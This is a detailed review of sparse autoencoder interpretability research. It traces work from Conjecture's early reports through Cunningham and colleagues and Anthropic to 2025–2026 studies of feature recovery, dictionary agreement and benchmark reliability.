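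Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 features from each method in every layer of Pythia-70M's residual stream. The learned features did much better than the alternatives in the early layers. By layer 4 their advantage over ICA had disappeared, and in the final layer they did little better than any of the alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues suggested that later features may be more complex, and that their effect on the output often explains them better than the text that activates them, which is all the scoring method uses.

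The scores were far from perfect even where the method did well. The first five features in the layer 1 dictionary, which is in arbitrary order, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The feature that scored 0.55 responded to the letter W and words beginning with it. The explanation for the lowest-scoring feature was "actions performed by a subject or object".

The comparison with ICA was also somewhat uneven. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*, a discussion of the paper, Cunningham explained that the team did not have a fast enough version of ICA and had given it 10 to 50 times less data than the autoencoders. The comparison may also have been unfair because the autoencoder's features are active only above a threshold, while a PCA direction is active on half of the space. Limiting PCA and ICA to the same number of active directions as the autoencoder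 closed only a small part of the gap.

Dictionaries with fewer features than the residual stream has dimensions were about as interpretable as larger ones, although they reproduced the activations less accurately. The interpretability scores therefore support the claim that the method finds interpretable directions, but provide little evidence about how many features the model has.

### Testing whether the model uses the features

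The paper's other main experiment tested whether features affect the model's behaviour, which the update had not done. It used a task called indirect object identification, in which a model given "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" should continue with "Bob". The researchers also ran a version in which "Vanessa" replaced "Bob", and recorded the strength of each feature at each token.

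They then ran the original sentence and changed selected features to their recorded values. For a residual stream vector x, the edit was

x′ = x + Σ (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ) fⱼ,

where fⱼ is the direction of feature j, cⱼ its strength in the original sentence, and c̄ⱼ its strength in the sentence with "Vanessa". The sum covers only the selected features. If these carry the information about the name, the model's predictions should move towards those for the other sentence. The researchers measured the remaining gap with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical.

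In layer 11 of Pythia-410M, editing the learned features required fewer features and smaller edits than editing PCA directions to achieve the same change. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, so the benefit came from sparsity and not simply from using an autoencoder. But the sparser dictionaries could not produce the full change, because they reproduced the activations less accurately. The result also covers only one simple task.

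These experiments covered several of the next steps that Sharkey and colleagues had listed in April: larger models, comparisons with neurons and random directions, automated labelling, and edits to features. Cunningham and colleagues also began to study circuits. They removed features from earlier layers one at a time to trace which ones activated a feature that predicts closing brackets. They also tried to find such connections directly from the model's weights, but this failed. The paper does not report a harder version of the toy data, a combination of features from several autoencoders, a Bayesian search for settings, or a rule for how the number of features grows with a model's dimensions.

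### What the dictionaries missed

When the researchers replaced the residual stream in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40, so the autoencoder had lost information the model needed. Preliminary work on OpenAI's GPT-2 small reduced the increase to 2.6 by also training the autoencoder to preserve the model's predictions.

Cunningham and colleagues also found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy as α varied. In the December report, Conjecture had hoped to identify the right settings from a flat stretch in the losses, which appeared on the toy data. Cunningham and colleagues saw no comparable bend in their curves. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to break activations into sparse features, though they thought confirming it would take many more experiments. If they are right, a layer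 may have no single true number of features.

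## Anthropic's larger experiment and later tests of feature recovery

Anthropic was already training similar sparse autoencoders on network activations when the December 2022 report appeared, according to a comment one of its researchers left under the report. Its toy data had been simpler than Conjecture's, with uncorrelated features that were all equally common. The team had not yet looked at any of Conjecture's three signs, and it had seen clear bends in the loss on artificial data but none on real data.

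Anthropic's resulting paper, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), credits Sharkey's team "for focusing on dictionary learning and especially the sparse autoencoder approach". Anthropic had been exploring that approach as one of several. The paper also describes Conjecture's language model as a one-layer transformer, but the models in both the December and April experiments had six layers.

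Sharkey later estimated that the December report had brought this line of research forward by 0.1 to 4 months. The low end is plausible because Anthropic already had a similar project under way. Sharkey also thought the two follow-up projects, one by Anthropic and one by Cunningham and colleagues, partly vindicated Conjecture's policy of publishing quick, unpolished results.

The April update's influence is harder to trace. It led directly to *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers*, in which Cunningham and Riggs set out to reproduce it, but later papers tend to cite the first report. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) and *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (2025) both cite the first report. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) cites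 the first report and uses its similarity measure, but does not cite the update. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) cites neither. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives a short history that mentions the paper by Cunningham and colleagues and traces the method back to decades of work on sparse coding.

### Undertraining and the amount of data

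Anthropic's transformer had a single layer with 512 MLP neurons. The team trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 hidden units on 8 billion activation vectors, using each vector only once. The largest autoencoder therefore had about 60,000 vectors per hidden unit, compared with fewer than 150 for Conjecture's in December.

The difference in data matters most for rare features. A feature active on one token in 100,000 would appear about 150 times in Conjecture's 15 million vectors and about 80,000 times in Anthropic's 8 billion. Bricken and colleagues found that more data made features "sharper" and easier to interpret, though this was a subjective judgement. Training for more steps at a lower learning rate also produced more features that looked real. However, the team changed the method in several other ways and did not test each change rigorously. The results support the general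 claim that these autoencoders need a lot of data, but they can't show how much of Conjecture's mismatch came from having too little.

Korznikov and colleagues found more specific evidence by tracking an autoencoder as it trained on activations from Gemma-2-2B, an open language model from Google. After 5 per cent of the training run, the autoencoder explained 80 per cent of the variance in the activations, close to its final 86 per cent, but most of its dictionary directions had barely moved from their random starting points. By then it had trained on about 25 million vectors, more than Conjecture had stored in December. Its dictionary had 73,728 units, somewhat fewer than Conjecture's largest.

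Two autoencoders that started from different random directions and stopped this early would have similar losses but very different dictionaries, which is the pattern the update attributed to undertraining. This shows that the proposed mechanism is real, though it is not a rerun of the December experiment, which used a different model and type of autoencoder.

### What happened to the old signs

Conjecture had hoped to use dead neurons to find the right dictionary size. Bricken and colleagues found that the number of dead neurons also depends on the training settings. High learning rates, small batches, repeated data and longer training tend to produce more of them. Early stopping could therefore explain why Conjecture saw no dead neurons in December, as the update implied. For the same reason, dead neurons in a well-trained dictionary do not prove that it has more units than the model has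 features.

Anthropic treated dead neurons as wasted capacity. At four points during training, the team looked for neurons that had not activated for 12,500 steps, or about 100 million vectors. It redirected each one towards an input the autoencoder was reconstructing badly and gave it small input weights so that it would not disturb the others. This increased the number of features that were probably interpretable.

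Many other units were active, but extremely rarely. In one dictionary, these units formed a group active on about one token in 10 million, while a second group was active on about one token in 100,000. Almost all the features in the second group were interpretable, but almost none in the first were. Bricken and colleagues suspected that these two groups partly explained the two peaks Huben had found in the similarities between dictionaries.

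They regarded the rarely active group as an artefact of training. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher who replicated the work, was less sure. More than half the features in Nanda's autoencoder were rarely active, and nearly all of these detected the same direction in the activations. The direction reappeared with different random seeds, which suggested that it was a property of the language model, but Nanda could not interpret it.

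The idea of a correct dictionary size also became doubtful. With 512 units, Anthropic's autoencoder had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096 units it had three, which responded mainly to letters, to digits, and to strings that encoded ordinary text. With 16,384 units it had many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. They suggest that dictionaries of different sizes may describe the same features at different resolutions, and that in some versions of the theory the "correct number of features" is not a well-defined quantity.

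The team also kept finding rarer features as it used larger dictionaries, so it did not think it had found all the features of its one-layer model. This makes it unwise to extrapolate from the update's estimate of 512 to 1,024 features in a layer with 64 MLP activations. It doesn't confirm the December figure of 100,000 either, because if features keep splitting, the count depends partly on the size of the dictionary.

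### Recovering known features

The early reports relied on the finding that autoencoders recover the true features of toy data. Korznikov and colleagues argue that earlier toy experiments were too easy because they typically had only about two features per dimension. In their own test, they placed 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder the correct dictionary size and level of sparsity.

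They tested four newer designs. TopK keeps a fixed number of the most active units for each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of inputs, JumpReLU learns activation thresholds, and Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of increasing size. None of them uses the L1 penalty, which makes an autoencoder understate the strength of features even when it has found the right directions. In the later review of the first report, Sharkey listed this shrinkage among the method's unsolved problems.

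In the easier version of the test, where all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three designs explained 67 to 73 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for instance, matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to identify the features, so the other designs' failure must have had another cause.

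In the harder version, the most common features were active on about one input in 16 and the rarest on about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, while the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made their toy data more like a language model's activations in other ways. Their benchmark has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features tend to occur together, and others form hierarchies in which a specific feature, such as a breed of dog, can be active only if a more general one is. They gave the autoencoders 4,096 units because they assumed that real dictionaries always have fewer units than a large model has features.

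No design recovered the features perfectly. The F1 score combines how often a feature is present when a unit activates with the share of the feature's appearances that the unit detects. The best autoencoders scored about 0.88, while simple classifiers trained with the correct answers averaged 0.97, so the information was available in the activations. The design with the best reconstruction was among the worst at finding features, because it used accidental overlaps between features to lower its error. Conjecture had seen a simpler form of this in December, when autoencoders with too weak a penalty reproduced the data well using the wrong directions.

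Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept that a dictionary with a quarter as many units as there are features is bound to mix some of them, but argue that real autoencoders have the same problem and that better designs should handle it. They read their results as a reason to improve autoencoders, since the benchmark's features are directions by construction and the theory behind the method therefore holds there.

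In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) help explain why some toy experiments succeed and others fail. They varied the number of features in 768 dimensions, with about 60 active at a time, and included the L1 design from the early work in their tests. The table gives the average cosine similarity between true and learned features, matched one-to-one, when all features were equally common.

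| True features | Features per dimension | L1 design | TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 6,144 | 8 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| 9,216 | 12 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| 12,288 | 16 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

The L1 design still worked well at eight features per dimension, the density of the April toy data, but it broke down as the features became more crowded. For existing designs in general, recovery also fell when some features were much rarer than others. TopK did worse than the L1 design here, although it was the only design to succeed in the equal-frequency test by Korznikov and colleagues. A good result on one toy dataset is therefore weak evidence about another, and nobody knows which dataset most resembles a real model.

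Choi and colleagues think much of the problem lies in the encoder, which has to estimate all the feature strengths in one step. They replaced it with a procedure that searches for the best sparse combination separately for each input, then re-estimates the strengths without the penalty to undo the shrinkage. This recovered the features almost perfectly in all 16 of their settings.

Bricken and colleagues had avoided such methods partly because they might be "too strong" and find features that the language model can't recover from its activations. A sparse autoencoder's encoder is about as powerful as a layer of the model, which makes this less likely. The objection applies to real models but not to the toy results, where the features are known.

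### Agreement between dictionaries

Conjecture used agreement between dictionaries as evidence that the dictionaries contained the true features. Anthropic found encouraging early signs of such agreement when it trained two transformers from different random seeds and measured how similarly their autoencoders' features responded to the same text. The median correlation between a feature and its closest counterpart was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

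Later results were less favourable. According to Choi and colleagues, Paulo and Belrose showed in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) that changing only the random seed can produce a substantially different dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, including Sharkey, went further in the title of their 2025 paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. If there is no single privileged set of features to find, disagreement between dictionaries need not mean that training has gone wrong.

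The toy experiments by Choi and colleagues offer some support for Conjecture's reasoning. Across their methods and settings, dictionaries that agreed more between seeds also tended to be closer to the true features, with a correlation of 0.90. Low agreement is therefore a useful warning sign, though two dictionaries can still agree because they share the same bias. On real vision and language models, their method improved agreement by about 18 per cent over the average of six existing designs.

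### Features of the model or of its input

Even a consistent, readable feature may reflect the text more than the model. Heap and colleagues tested this by training autoencoders on Pythia language models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. The random models had learned nothing, but their features received automated interpretability scores similar to those of the trained models' features. Scores were much lower in a control that gave each token new random values every time it appeared. The readable features of a random model therefore seem to come from regularities in its input.

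The trained and random models did differ in the kind of feature they produced. In the trained models, but not the random ones, features became less tied to individual tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they represented more abstract properties.

Bricken and colleagues had already found something similar in 2023. Features from a randomised version of their transformer had a higher median automated score than those from the trained one, because many of them responded to a single token. The trained model's features did better in human ratings and in a test of whether a feature's description could be used to predict which tokens the feature made more likely. Median accuracy in that test was 74 per cent for the trained model's features and 50 per cent, the level of chance, for the random model's. Evidence about a feature's effects is therefore more convincing than a list of the passages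 that activate it, and the April slides provided only such lists.

Anthropic's feature for Arabic script shows how much such a list can leave out. When the feature was strongly active, 98 per cent of the tokens were in Arabic script, but when it was barely active, only 25 per cent were. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, which is evidence that the model used it.

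Korznikov and colleagues also questioned the standard scores. They trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B while keeping every dictionary direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction. The restricted autoencoder scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a normal one. In a test of editing one fact without disturbing others, the restricted autoencoder scored 0.73 and the normal one scored 0.72.

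The restriction still leaves the directions considerable room to change. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen feature at right angles to that starting direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Chance would give about 0.09 in a space and dictionary of this size, so the restricted autoencoder may have learned a good deal. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the editing score fell to about 0.55 and the variance explained fell from 85 to 57 per cent. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

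Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that two standard benchmark scores can fall as training continues. Anyone who used them to check for undertraining could conclude that the less trained autoencoder was better.

### Cost and current use

The December report raised the concern that extracting features from the largest models might take more compute than training them, which made building networks without superposition look attractive. Anthropic tried this and gave it up because neurons remained polysemantic even when only one could be active at a time. Suppose a model has one on-off neuron and four equally likely features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron represents one feature, the model can't distinguish the other three, and its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. Representing two features lowers the loss to ln 2, or about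 0.69, so training favours a polysemantic neuron.

Bricken and colleagues still shared the concern about how much computation and data the method would need. They calculated that an autoencoder with 100 times as many units as a layer of 10,000 neurons would have about 20 billion parameters, and that it might need much of the original training data to find rare features. Korznikov and colleagues have since needed only about 12 hours on one graphics card to train each of their autoencoders, and other researchers have trained autoencoders on large models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. But nobody has shown that a dictionary of practical size captures all of a large model's features.

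By 2026, as Choi and colleagues describe, researchers were using sparse autoencoders to explain vision and language models, look for hidden biases in models and datasets, and identify possible factors in scientific and medical data. But in March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had reported negative results on practical tasks and given sparse autoencoder research lower priority.

Some of the work on better designs is now automated. In the discussion of *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, a commenter warned that many gains from such research may be noise, because an AI system can try far more ideas than a person can. Chanin's audit gives some reason for concern. It compared four similar autoencoders, each trained from three random seeds, and on several benchmarks a different autoencoder scored best for each seed.
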